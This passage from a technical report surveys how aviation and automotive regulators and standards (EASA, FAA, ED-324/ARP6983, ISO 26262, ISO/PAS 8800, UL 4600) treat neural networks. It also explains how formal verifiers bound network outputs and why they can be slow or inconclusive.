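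The proposal responds to the chapter of the AI Act that includes Article 15. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft, but Article 108 amends the EU's basic regulation on aviation so that aviation's own rules take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA says on its consultation page that the proposal aims to support AI in the aviation domains that Article 108 identifies and to build a framework that could extend to other domains later.

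Even when final, the specifications will be EASA decisions, not Commission regulations. The terms of reference for the rulemaking task, RMT.0742, list detailed specifications among the EASA decisions that the agency intends to amend, along with certification specifications and acceptable means of compliance. They separately list the EU regulations that the task affects, which range from pilot licensing to aerodromes.

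Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. As of 10 September, EASA had not yet responded to them, and a second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation, was still to come (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). EASA's summary of NPA 2025-07 doesn't mention formal methods, but it is only a few sentences long, so this is weak evidence about whether the specifications themselves do.

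EASA is still revising its guidance. On 3 June 2026 it released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA, the new issue adds Level 3 systems, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules or logic) and reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. Reinforcement learning widens the verification problem because an agent trained this way acts repeatedly. The natural safety question is whether its actions can lead to an unsafe state (reachability), which a verifier can't answer without a model of the environment.

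### The draft industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983

EASA plans to complete its list of means of compliance partly from industry standards, but the most important standard is late. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, a US-based engineering association, has worked on it since 2019. EUROCAE calls its half of the committee WG-114 and the standard ED-324, while SAE calls its half G-34 and the standard ARP6983. The members come from companies, universities and aviation authorities. In April 2021 they published a statement of concerns, concluding that traditional development assurance was not enough by itself for machine learning.

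The fullest public description of the draft is SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting in August 2025. It describes Draft 7, so details may since have changed. The first issue covers aircraft with and without crew, as well as air traffic management and navigation services, but not human factors or information security. It applies only to models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and don't change afterwards, and only up to DAL C or the equivalent levels for ground systems. Developers still have to carry out a functional hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the assessment gives a level higher than C.

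The draft defines a single unit, the machine learning constituent, which includes the models, the data processing they need and the hardware or software that implements them. Existing standards still apply outside that unit. Within it, the severity of a possible failure determines which objectives a developer must meet and which records they must produce.

The committee has considered formal methods. In March 2025, EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) announced a video on topics including "the use of formal methods in ED-324/ARP6983". The speakers were Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace, who co-wrote the comparison with Bezzecchi and Fabre, and Steve Beland of Boeing. A 2024 NASA report on evidence for certification also lists formal methods for specifying, analysing and checking properties as part of the verification work for machine learning constituents. These sources show that the draft deals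 with formal methods, but not whether it makes them an objective, and the presentation to the FAA doesn't mention them.

Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, gives an idea of what such a check could look like. The slides concern surrogate models, networks that stand in for a slower calculation, and introduce verification under the heading of robustness in ARP6983. For an input X, let Ω be the inputs within 5 percent of it, and let lᵢ(X) and uᵢ(X) be the lowest and highest acceptable values of output i. Ducoffe then defines

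g(Z; X) = maxᵢ max( fᵢ(Z) − uᵢ(X), lᵢ(X) − fᵢ(Z) )

The first term is positive when an output is too high, and the second when it is too low. If g is at most zero for every Z in Ω, all outputs stay within their limits, which proves the property. If g is positive for some Z in Ω, that Z is a counterexample. Under ISO/IEC 24029-2, this is a sensitivity property with thresholds that can vary between inputs.

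Such proofs can conflict with the draft's approach, which SAE International and EUROCAE describe as performance-based. The two organizations equate safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A network that errs on one input in a thousand could be acceptable on those terms, but a verifier would find one of the errors and report the property as false. A developer could combine the two approaches by proving only a few critical properties and accepting an error rate for the rest, though somebody has to decide which properties allow no exceptions. According to the slides, a model may also qualify with open problem reports, which are records of known defects, so a counterexample need not disqualify it.

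Publication has been delayed repeatedly. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, gave a target of 31 December 2025. By August 2025, after a first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, the committee was aiming for June 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that the target then moved to 31 December 2026 and that the document was still marked "Draft" on 2 October. A second issue is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

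### The FAA's position

The FAA began later than EASA. It takes individual projects through its existing process and intends to generalise from them, whereas EASA writes general objectives first and then applies them to projects. The FAA's *Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance* (2024) is a strategy document and creates no obligations. It recommends starting with low-risk functions and introducing new methods only where existing ones are clearly inadequate. It limits initial approvals to "learned" AI, which is fixed before deployment, as distinct from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in service.

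The main instrument is the Issue Paper, in which the FAA and an applicant record how they have resolved a new certification question. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one for a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. The pilot is free to ignore the advice, so the function is at DAL D, which is why Collins chose it. The company gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its ODD, and its training data and process, along with test results showing that the network met its requirements. The FAA approved the resulting method of compliance, which covers equipment under several FAA technical standards.

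This is a real approval route for a neural network, and the verification evidence that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe consists of test results. But it is a weak precedent for anything more critical, because at level D DO-178C doesn't require structural coverage or tracing of source code to detailed requirements, the two checks that fit networks worst. Both are required at level C. The older algorithm probably also made testing easier, because it can supply a reference answer for any input the testers choose, which is not possible for a network that looks for runways in camera images.

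For more demanding functions, the FAA intends to rely on industry consensus standards, as EASA does. Both regulators are waiting for ED-324/ARP6983, whose treatment of formal methods could shape practice in the US and Europe. Until it is published, applicants who want credit for a proof have to negotiate it in an Issue Paper in the US or a Certification Review Item in Europe.

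## What do automotive standards ask for?

The car industry has had a published document on the safety of AI systems, ISO/PAS 8800, since December 2024. Aviation does not have one yet. The car industry's main standard for ordinary software, ISO 26262, has listed formal verification as a method since at least the 2011 edition, which *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) analyses. ISO 26262 doesn't oblige a manufacturer to prove anything about a neural network, and ISO/PAS 8800 does not appear to either. UL 4600, a US standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, prescribes no method but calls for developers to justify the evidence they choose.

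### Formal verification of ordinary software

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. The rigour it requires depends on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A (lowest) to D (highest). Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S0 to S3), for exposure, or how often the situation arises (E1 to E4), and for how hard it is to control (C0 to C3). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that converts these ratings into a level. If no rating is zero, the level depends on the sum of the three numbers: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower sums give "QM", for quality management, which falls outside the ASIL scheme.

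Part 6 deals with software. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) lists 14 methods for verifying a software unit and grades each one by ASIL. "++" means highly recommended, "+" means recommended, and "o" means no recommendation for or against. Half of the list is enough to show where formal verification stands:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair programming | + | + | + | + |
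| Inspection | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Semi-formal verification | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| **Formal verification** | **o** | **o** | **+** | **+** |
| Static analysis based on abstract interpretation | + | + | + | + |
| Requirements-based test | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Fault injection test | + | + | + | ++ |

The table for software architecture gives formal verification the same four grades, and the table for integrated software does not list it. Formal verification is never graded "++". At ASIL D, it has the same grade as pair programming and a lower grade than inspection and testing.

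The methods are also alternatives. A developer "shall" apply an appropriate combination of them and give a rationale for it, and "should" prefer the methods with higher grades. A developer can therefore reach ASIL D without any formal proof, and the preference for higher grades even favors doing so.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 names abstract interpretation as a way to verify neural networks. ISO 26262 also recommends it, with a "+" at every level, but for finding source code mistakes such as uninitialized variables. A network's code can be free of these mistakes and still run with bad weights.

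NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* describes a process for proving properties of conventional code using SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada. Programmers write a requirement as a contract next to the function it applies to, for example that a braking command always lies between zero and a stated maximum. A tool then proves that the code meets the contract and is free of run-time errors such as division by zero. NVIDIA exempts proven code from the complexity limit it sets for other code. The requirement must be stated in terms the program also uses, so nobody can write such a contract for a function that returns "true" whenever an image shows a pedestrian.

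### Hazards without a malfunction

A network that misses a pedestrian in low sun may have no fault in the sense of ISO 26262, because every line of code does what the programmers intended. ISO 21448 covers such cases. Its subject is "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which includes harm from performance limits, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse. Developers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

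Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm describe a car that offers hands-off driving only on motorways. On a similar road close to a motorway, the system gets the car's location wrong and makes the offer, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane. The team rates this hazard S2, E2 and C2, which adds up to 6 and so gives QM under ISO 26262. But ISO 21448 requires the developer to assess the residual risk, because severity and controllability are both above zero. Because of the QM rating, ISO 26262 would make no recommendation on formal verification for the network that located the car, although an error by that network can cause a collision.

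Developers set an acceptance criterion for residual risk, such as the system being at least as safe as a competent human driver, and turn it into measurable targets. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of one undesired event per million kilometres. Developers can estimate such a rate from driving and simulation, but not from a verifier's results alone, because those don't show how often each input occurs on the road.

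### How ISO/PAS 8800 joins the two

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for its functional insufficiencies. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the trained model falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while conventional code that prepares its inputs stays under ISO 26262. The "+" for formal verification at ASIL C and D therefore applies directly to the code around a network but not to its weights. ISO's August 2024 draft has an annex section on tailoring Part 6 to machine learning, but the annex is informative, so it sets no requirements.

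ISO explains in the introduction that it cannot give detailed requirements for processes or products, because the uses of AI in vehicles vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. The developer instead builds an assurance argument for each project, starting from safety requirements for the AI element.

The best public account of how to derive those requirements is by Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. Hawkins sits on the British committee that mirrors the ISO committee responsible for ISO/PAS 8800. The example is a network that detects road signs:

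1. *Vehicle.* Safety analysis under ISO 26262 sets how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles.
2. *AI component.* Engineers take the camera's frame rate, the vehicle's speed and its braking distance into account. They arrive at a requirement to detect stop signs on the planned path in 95 percent of frames within 80 metres. Other requirements limit false detections and position errors.
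3. *Machine learning.* A single score, mean average precision, combines misses, false detections and position errors. It has to be at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.
4. *Data.* The developer collects or generates samples for every viable combination of those conditions.

The resulting requirements on the network are rates and averages. So are the requirements that Abbaspour and colleagues derive for the network that decides whether a car is on a suitable road. It has to be right at least 99 percent of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. The second requirement is the one that matters for safety, and it is much stricter. At five outputs per second, the network produces 180,000 outputs in ten hours, so 99 percent accuracy would allow 1,800 errors.

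The first step in this chain is a weak point. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component. The older standards don't achieve this for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but can ask a human to take over. Without such a target, a developer has no principled way to choose the perturbation radius or the share of images the proofs should cover.

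### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of verification

The requirements that Hawkins restates include compulsory testing but not formal proof. The developer "shall" verify that the AI system meets its safety requirements and provide confidence that it has no unintended functions. The developer must also test the integrated system and every component that can run by itself. Each test case needs pass/fail criteria, and the cases must adequately cover the safety requirements within the specified input space.

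ISO refers developers back to Part 6 of ISO 26262 for ways to derive test cases, such as analysing requirements and boundary values. Part 6 lists those methods in a different table from the one that grades formal verification.

The contents list has headings for "AI component testing", "Methods for testing the AI component" and "Virtual testing vs physical testing", but none for formal verification. The clauses, which ISO sells for 227 Swiss francs, may still list it as an option. The introduction's examples of further guidance on AI include Part 1 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, an overview of robustness methods, but not Part 2, which covers formal methods. Because these are only examples, the omission is weak evidence that the committee attached little importance to proofs.

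Specialists who have applied ISO/PAS 8800 disagree on whether formal methods can help. Hawkins uses them alongside tests for fog, which is hard for the sign detector's camera. A technique called DeepCert supplies both kinds of evidence, and the selected model keeps its required precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The 0.90 is a mean precision, which looks more like a test result than a proven one.

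Skoglund and colleagues, from the Swedish research institute RISE, write that most AI models are too opaque for formal methods to show whether they meet their safety requirements. They recommend a combination of tests, such as statistical testing, adding noise to the inputs, and using the model's gradients to search for failures. They test a network that estimates the charge in a car battery by feeding it disturbed sensor readings. They also add a simple monitor without AI that can block the network's output when voltage and temperature indicate danger.

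This is too strong as a general claim, since Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of collision-avoidance networks in 2017. A battery estimator may even be one of the easier candidates, because it takes sensor readings instead of pixels. But Skoglund and colleagues are right about the most important requirement, that the estimate stay close to the true charge. A verifier cannot check this because it analyzes only the network, and the true charge depends on the battery's chemistry.

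ISO/PAS 8800 is still in its first edition. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO must convert into another type of document or withdraw within six years, in this case by the end of 2030. An annex of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving systems, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to those systems.

### UL 4600 and the safety case

The third and current edition of UL 4600, from March 2023, extended the standard to self-driving trucks. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) explains that the standard centres on a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The argument starts with a claim such as "the shuttle is acceptably safe on this route". The developer breaks this down into smaller claims until each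 can be supported directly by evidence such as a test report, an analysis or a proof.

According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard prescribes the topics that a safety case must address, partly through long lists of prompts. For example, the scope includes the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased training and test data, and of imprecise simulation models. A team has to deal with biased test data, but may choose how. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and says that teams are expected to add items to the prompts where their product needs them.

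UL 4600 has no counterpart to the "++" and "+" of ISO 26262, so it does not officially rank a proof above or below a test. Developers have more freedom as a result, but the reviewers of the argument have more to judge. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes an assessor who mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess its technical substance. The assessor's report gives the degree of conformity but not the contents of the safety case, which the developer need not publish. An irrelevant proof may therefore be easiest to spot for colleagues of those who produced it.

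### A pedestrian detector under both documents

Suppose a company builds a driverless shuttle. The shuttle's software cuts regions out of the camera image, and a network labels each region "pedestrian" or "other". The company has proved local robustness around each of 1,000 test images of pedestrians, with ε = 0.02 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, the company would first derive requirements, as Hawkins does for stop signs. It might require the network to detect pedestrians on the planned path in a stated share of frames within a stated distance, and to keep this up in rain, fog and glare. The thousand proofs don't establish either requirement. They support a narrower claim about small pixel changes, and the company needs other evidence for nearly everything else:

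| Claim | Do the proofs support it? | What else the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| No change within ε hides the pedestrian in these 1,000 images | Yes | Reasons to trust the verifier, and to believe that the program on board behaves like the network it analysed |
| Camera noise does not hide pedestrians | Only in part | Noise measurements, and tests on noisy images |
| The network detects enough pedestrians on the route | Very little | Tests on independent, representative images |
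| It still does so in rain, fog and glare | No | Tests in each condition, or a proof about a model of that condition |
| It does not mistake other objects for pedestrians | No, because every image shows a pedestrian | Tests on images without pedestrians |
| The software finds the right regions and positions | No, because the proofs cover only the labels | Tests of the complete detector |
| Collisions are rare enough | No | Simulation, track tests and supervised driving |

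An assessor who follows UL 4600 could start by asking which hazard the property addresses. An attacker who alters the image data inside the computer is largely out of scope, because UL 4600 leaves most of information security to other documents. Physical attacks are in scope, but the proofs don't cover an attack such as a sticker on a coat, which changes a few pixels a lot instead of all pixels slightly.

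Camera noise is a better answer, but it depends on how strong the noise is. Suppose the noise in each pixel follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, half of ε, and a region has 5,000 pixels. About 4.6 percent of the pixels, or 230, will then change by more than ε (0.02), so the proof doesn't cover almost any noisy version of a test image. The noise would have to be about half as strong for the proof to cover most of them.

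Fog can change pixels by far more than ε. A simple model of haze mixes each pixel with a light grey of, say, 0.8. At a haze level of 0.5, a dark pixel at 0.2 becomes 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, a change of 0.3, or fifteen times ε. The company could instead try to prove that the label stays the same at every haze level from 0 to 0.5. That property would be closer to a real hazard, but its relevance would still depend on how well the formula represents fog.

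The assessor should also ask what the proofs assume about the test images. If someone labelled a litter bin as a pedestrian, a proof around that image shows that the network repeats the mistake on every image the proof covers. The prompt about incorrect test data therefore applies to proofs as much as to tests. The assessor would also want to know whether the company analysed the exact weights that the shuttle runs, and why anyone should trust the verifier. ISO 26262's rules on confidence in software tools are relevant to this last question.

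Finally, the assessor needs to know how many images the company tried. If it drew 1,000 pedestrian images at random from the shuttle's future surroundings and proved the network robust on all of them, there is 95 percent confidence that the network lacks this robustness on less than about 0.3 percent of such images. This is a stronger result than 1,000 passed tests. But if the company tried 5,000 images and reported only the 1,000 successes, it proved robustness on only 20 percent. The other 4,000 could be the images taken at dusk or those with children half hidden behind parked cars.

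ISO/PAS 8800 gives the company a reason to disclose those 4,000. According to Hawkins, a developer "shall" tell the team responsible for the whole vehicle if the AI system meets a safety requirement in only part of its input space. If robustness within ε is one of the safety requirements, the developer clearly has to report a counterexample. It is less clear whether the developer has to report a timeout, because the network may be robust there, but unless the vehicle team is told, it can't plan a slower speed or a second sensor for those conditions.

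## How do verifiers prove a property, and why do they fail?

Most verifiers prove a property by computing bounds on the network's output over the whole input set. If every value within the bounds is acceptable, the property holds. Loose bounds are quick to compute but often give an inconclusive result, while exact bounds can take too long to compute in practice.

A very small network is enough to show this. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and its output is the difference between two identical hidden neurons:

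h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(x)

y = h₁ − h₂

The output y is always 0, so the property to prove, |y| ≤ 0.25, is true. Few trained networks contain exact duplicate neurons, but most contain neurons that respond to the same inputs, which is enough to cause the same problem.

### Interval bounds

In interval analysis, the verifier computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, one layer at a time. Since x is between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 1. The bounds on their difference are therefore 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. These are well outside ±0.25, so the result is inconclusive.

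The calculation is correct, but y can never equal 1. That would require h₁ = 1, which happens only when x = 1, and h₂ = 0, which happens only when x ≤ 0. The intervals don't reflect that both neurons depend on the same x. The method is very fast, though, taking about as much computation as running the network twice.

### Linear bounds

A verifier can keep track of x by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. This is easy for a neuron whose input is always positive or always negative, because the ReLU is itself a straight line there. The difficulty lies with undecided neurons, whose input z can have either sign. If z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the tightest convex set around the ReLU (one without dents or holes) is a triangle:

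max(0, z) ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so

max(0, x) ≤ h ≤ (x + 1)/2

At x = 0 an actual ReLU outputs 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to 0.5. One neuron can therefore output 0.5 while the other outputs 0, so the bounds on y are [−0.5, 0.5]. This range is half as wide as before but still too wide to prove the property. These bounds would have been enough to prove |y| ≤ 0.6.

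Finding the best bounds that the triangle allows means solving an optimisation problem for each bound on each neuron. Practical networks can have millions of neurons, as Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. CROWN and related methods avoid this by replacing the bent lower edge of the triangle with a single line, h ≥ αx, where the slope α is between 0 and 1. The verifier then substitutes these lines backwards from the output to the input. In the example this gives

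y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx = 0.5 + (0.5 − α)x

The right-hand side has a maximum of 0.5 + |0.5 − α|. This bound is 1 when the slope α is 0 or 1, which is no better than intervals, and falls to 0.5 when α is 0.5, which is as good as the full triangle. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, adjusts the slopes step by step on graphics processors to tighten the bounds.

### Zonotopes and star sets

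A zonotope describes each neuron by a linear expression plus an error term. For the two neurons in the example the expressions are

h₁ = x/2 + 1/4 + e₁/4

h₂ = x/2 + 1/4 + e₂/4

where e₁ and e₂ are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. Subtracting them gives y = (e₁ − e₂)/4, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. The x terms cancel, which intervals could not achieve. The errors don't cancel, because the verifier gives each neuron its own error term and has no way to know that the two are always equal.

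Star sets add linear constraints to such expressions. A star set can represent the triangle exactly, and a verifier can split a star in two where a ReLU's input is 0. Splitting at x = 0 gives one star in which both neurons are 0 and another in which both equal x, so y = 0 in each. Splitting keeps the analysis exact, but the number of stars can double at every undecided neuron.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how one tool, NNV, handles this computational burden. NNV first searches for a counterexample by running the network on sample inputs. If it finds none, it tries a coarse star-set approximation, then a tighter one, and then exact analysis where feasible. It stops when it has an answer or runs out of time.

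### Exact encodings

Another approach is to write the network and the negation of the property as constraints and give them to a general solver. Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

Mixed-integer programming does this with a switch for each undecided neuron, a variable a that has to be 0 or 1. The encoding that Sälzer and Lange (2022) give in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* amounts to the following for a neuron in the example:

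h − s = x, h ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, h ≤ a, s ≤ 1 − a

If a = 1, then s must be 0 and h = x, so the neuron is on. If a = 0, then h must be 0 and the neuron is off. (The limits of 1 come from the range of x. Other neurons need their own limits, so the verifier has to bound them first.)

Solvers usually begin by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, because that makes the problem easy to solve. Adding h ≤ a to h − x ≤ 1 − a then gives 2h ≤ 1 + x, which is the upper edge of the triangle. An exact solver therefore starts from the same loose bounds as the triangle and becomes exact only by trying 0 and 1 for the switches.

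SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers combine a search over true-or-false choices with a solver for linear inequalities. The obvious way to encode a ReLU with input x and output h is as a choice between "x ≥ 0 and h = x" and "x < 0 and h = 0". *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* explains that the solver may then try every combination of choices. Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex to postpone these choices. It temporarily allows neurons' inputs and outputs to violate the ReLU equation and repairs one such pair at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing the same neuron five times. In the example, it eventually has to split because the linear constraints alone allow y to exceed 0.25.

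Postponing the choices made a large difference on the collision-avoidance networks. Katz and colleagues tested several solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, answered three within about a second and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, it was quick whenever it could avoid splitting and timed out whenever it could not. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. However, all eight queries had solutions, so the comparison gives little evidence of how the solvers perform when they have to prove that no solution exists.

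### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines fast bounds with case analysis. The verifier first bounds the whole problem. If the result is inconclusive, it splits the problem in two and bounds each part, repeating until it has proved every part or found a counterexample. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) calls branch and bound the most effective complete method at present. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes Reluplex as a version of branch and bound that doesn't prioritise any part of the problem over another.

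In the example, one split at x = 0 is enough. For x ≤ 0, both neurons are off and y = 0 − 0 = 0. For x ≥ 0, both are on and y = x − x = 0. The network is linear in each case, so the verifier needs no approximation.

The split doesn't have to hit the kink. Suppose the verifier cuts at x = 0.5 instead:

- From 0.5 to 1 both neurons are on, so y = 0.
- From −1 to 0.5 the triangle gives bounds of ±0.33, which is inconclusive. The verifier cuts this part in half at −0.25.
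- From −1 to −0.25 both neurons are off, so y = 0.
- From −0.25 to 0.5 the neurons are still undecided, but the triangle has shrunk and gives ±0.17, which is within the limit.

That makes three parts instead of two. Interval bounds would need five. Splitting at 0 settles the negative half, but on [0, 1] the intervals still give y between −1 and 1 because they don't track the shared x, so the verifier has to cut that half into four parts, each 0.25 wide. Bounds that are faster to compute save time on each part, but the verifier spends some of that time checking more parts.

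Verifiers can split on inputs, as here, or on neurons, treating a chosen neuron as on in one case and off in the other. In the example, the two are equivalent because each neuron's input is x itself. In general, splitting on inputs works best when the network has few inputs. PyRAT, a French tool, splits on inputs for smaller networks and on neurons for larger ones, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

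The number of cases can grow exponentially. A network that adds up the outputs of k copies of the example, each with its own input, still always outputs 0. With the triangle, each undecided copy adds 0.5 to the upper bound, so even one pushes the bound above the limit of 0.25. A verifier that splits on neurons therefore has to decide all k copies in every case, which makes 2ᵏ cases. Ten copies need 1,024 cases and thirty need about a billion. A person would notice that the copies don't affect each other and check them one at a time, in 2k cases. In a trained network the neurons do affect each other, and there is usually no such shortcut.

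Most searches stop well short of the worst case. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 percent of the ReLUs decided all the others. Their verifier also used contradictions to skip parts of the search. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused a contradiction, the verifier could undo the last three without exploring them further. NeuralSAT, a more recent tool, bases its whole search on this idea.

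Even so, a proof can take considerable work. One property of the collision-avoidance networks requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits to prove this for 41 networks, and it timed out on four others. The number of splits is still tiny compared with the 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) conceivable cases for each network.

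### Why no method is fast on every network

The NP-completeness proof by Katz and colleagues shows why this exponential growth is probably unavoidable in the worst case. It turns a famous hard problem, 3-SAT, into a verification problem. A 3-SAT problem consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

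1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))

Here a, b and c are the values of the three terms. The result is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The results for n clauses add up to n exactly when every clause is true. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, along with every other problem in the class NP. Most computer scientists believe that is impossible.

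The original proof had gaps. A network's inputs are real numbers, so the construction has to force each one close to 0 or 1, but the part meant to do this also lets through 0.5. With every input at 0.5, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true even if the formula has no solution. Sälzer and Lange repaired this and a gap in the other half of the proof, which had set no limit on how many digits a counterexample might need. The theorem is still true, and they showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They also showed that it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

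Having few inputs also helps, but only to a degree. A single layer of 300 ReLUs with five inputs has at most about 20 billion linear pieces, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰, and a verifier could in principle check them one by one. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that no algorithm's running time can scale much better with the number of inputs than this brute-force enumeration does. It concludes that practical verifiers need heuristics or networks designed to be easy to verify.

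Exact coincidences between weights, like the two equal neurons in the example, don't fully explain why some networks are hard to verify. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) considers an adversary who picks a network with weights between −1 and 1, after which random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 shifts every weight. The paper proves that no sound and complete verifier has a polynomial expected running time for every such network, assuming that fast randomised algorithms can't solve all problems in NP.

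These theorems show that every method is slow on some networks, but those networks encode logic puzzles rather than being trained on data. The theorems therefore don't settle how hard a particular network is to verify, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. An applicant can't explain a timeout on a 300-neuron network by citing NP-completeness, and a certifier can't infer from one quick proof that the next will be quick.

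### Limits of relaxations

Relaxations avoid the exponential running time by computing looser bounds. Several theorems describe how much precision they lose, each for a certain class of relaxations.

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) shows that interval analysis can fail on a problem with only three points. A classifier has to return a negative number at −2, a positive one at 0 and a negative one at 2. Neighbourhoods around these points don't overlap if their radius is below 1, and a network with one hidden layer can classify all three neighbourhoods correctly at every such radius. But interval analysis can't prove that any ReLU network, however large, is correct at all of these radii. The network's output would have to cross 0 at both −1 and 1, and the interval bounds are then so loose that they include 0 for some range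 strictly between those two points, even though the real output there is positive.

This theorem assumes that robustness must be proved for every radius up to 1. It may not apply to a deep network at a smaller fixed radius, and earlier work had shown that networks suited to interval analysis can approximate any continuous function. The limit is stricter for networks with only one hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues show that interval analysis can't prove such a network robust at radius 0.5 for nine or more points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels.

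Salman and colleagues studied the larger class of methods that relax each layer separately, which includes intervals, CROWN and the basic zonotope methods. For ReLU networks, none of these can give tighter bounds than the triangle. To measure the practical effect, they used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds the triangle allows. The table shows their results for a normally trained digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and ε = 0.03. The exact solver had a time limit of one hour.

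| Method | Proved robust | Wrong label or counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast linear bounds, plus an attack | 24.2% | 20.4% | 55.5% |
| Best layer-by-layer relaxation, plus the same attack | 34.3% | 20.4% | 45.3% |
| Mixed-integer programming | 51.3% | 20.4% | 28.2% |

Even the best possible relaxation of this kind left nearly half of the images undecided, a limit known as the convex relaxation barrier. A theorem establishes that the limit exists, but the evidence for how severe it is comes from experiments on fairly small image networks. It was much milder for networks trained to be easy to verify.

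The barrier doesn't apply to branch and bound or to exact solvers, as Salman and colleagues note. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) also overcomes this barrier with a relaxation that still handles one neuron at a time, but is tighter because it treats each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. The tighter relaxation makes no difference in the running example, where each neuron has only one input.

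Relaxing several neurons together helps there. If the verifier considers h₁ and h₂ jointly, the tightest convex set around all possible combinations satisfies h₁ = h₂, which proves y = 0 without any splitting. Joint relaxation also helps when a network computes the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, while a multi-neuron relaxation gives the correct value, 1. Mao and colleagues recount that no ReLU network for this function has exact triangle bounds, so rewriting the network wouldn't fix the problem. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) found no such fundamental limit for functions of a single variable.

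Mao and colleagues then asked whether multi-neuron relaxations could replace splitting altogether, and proved that they can't. In one of their examples, the first part of a network can produce the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the point halfway between them, (1, 1). Any convex set that contains the first two also contains the third. The rest of the network computes

|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|

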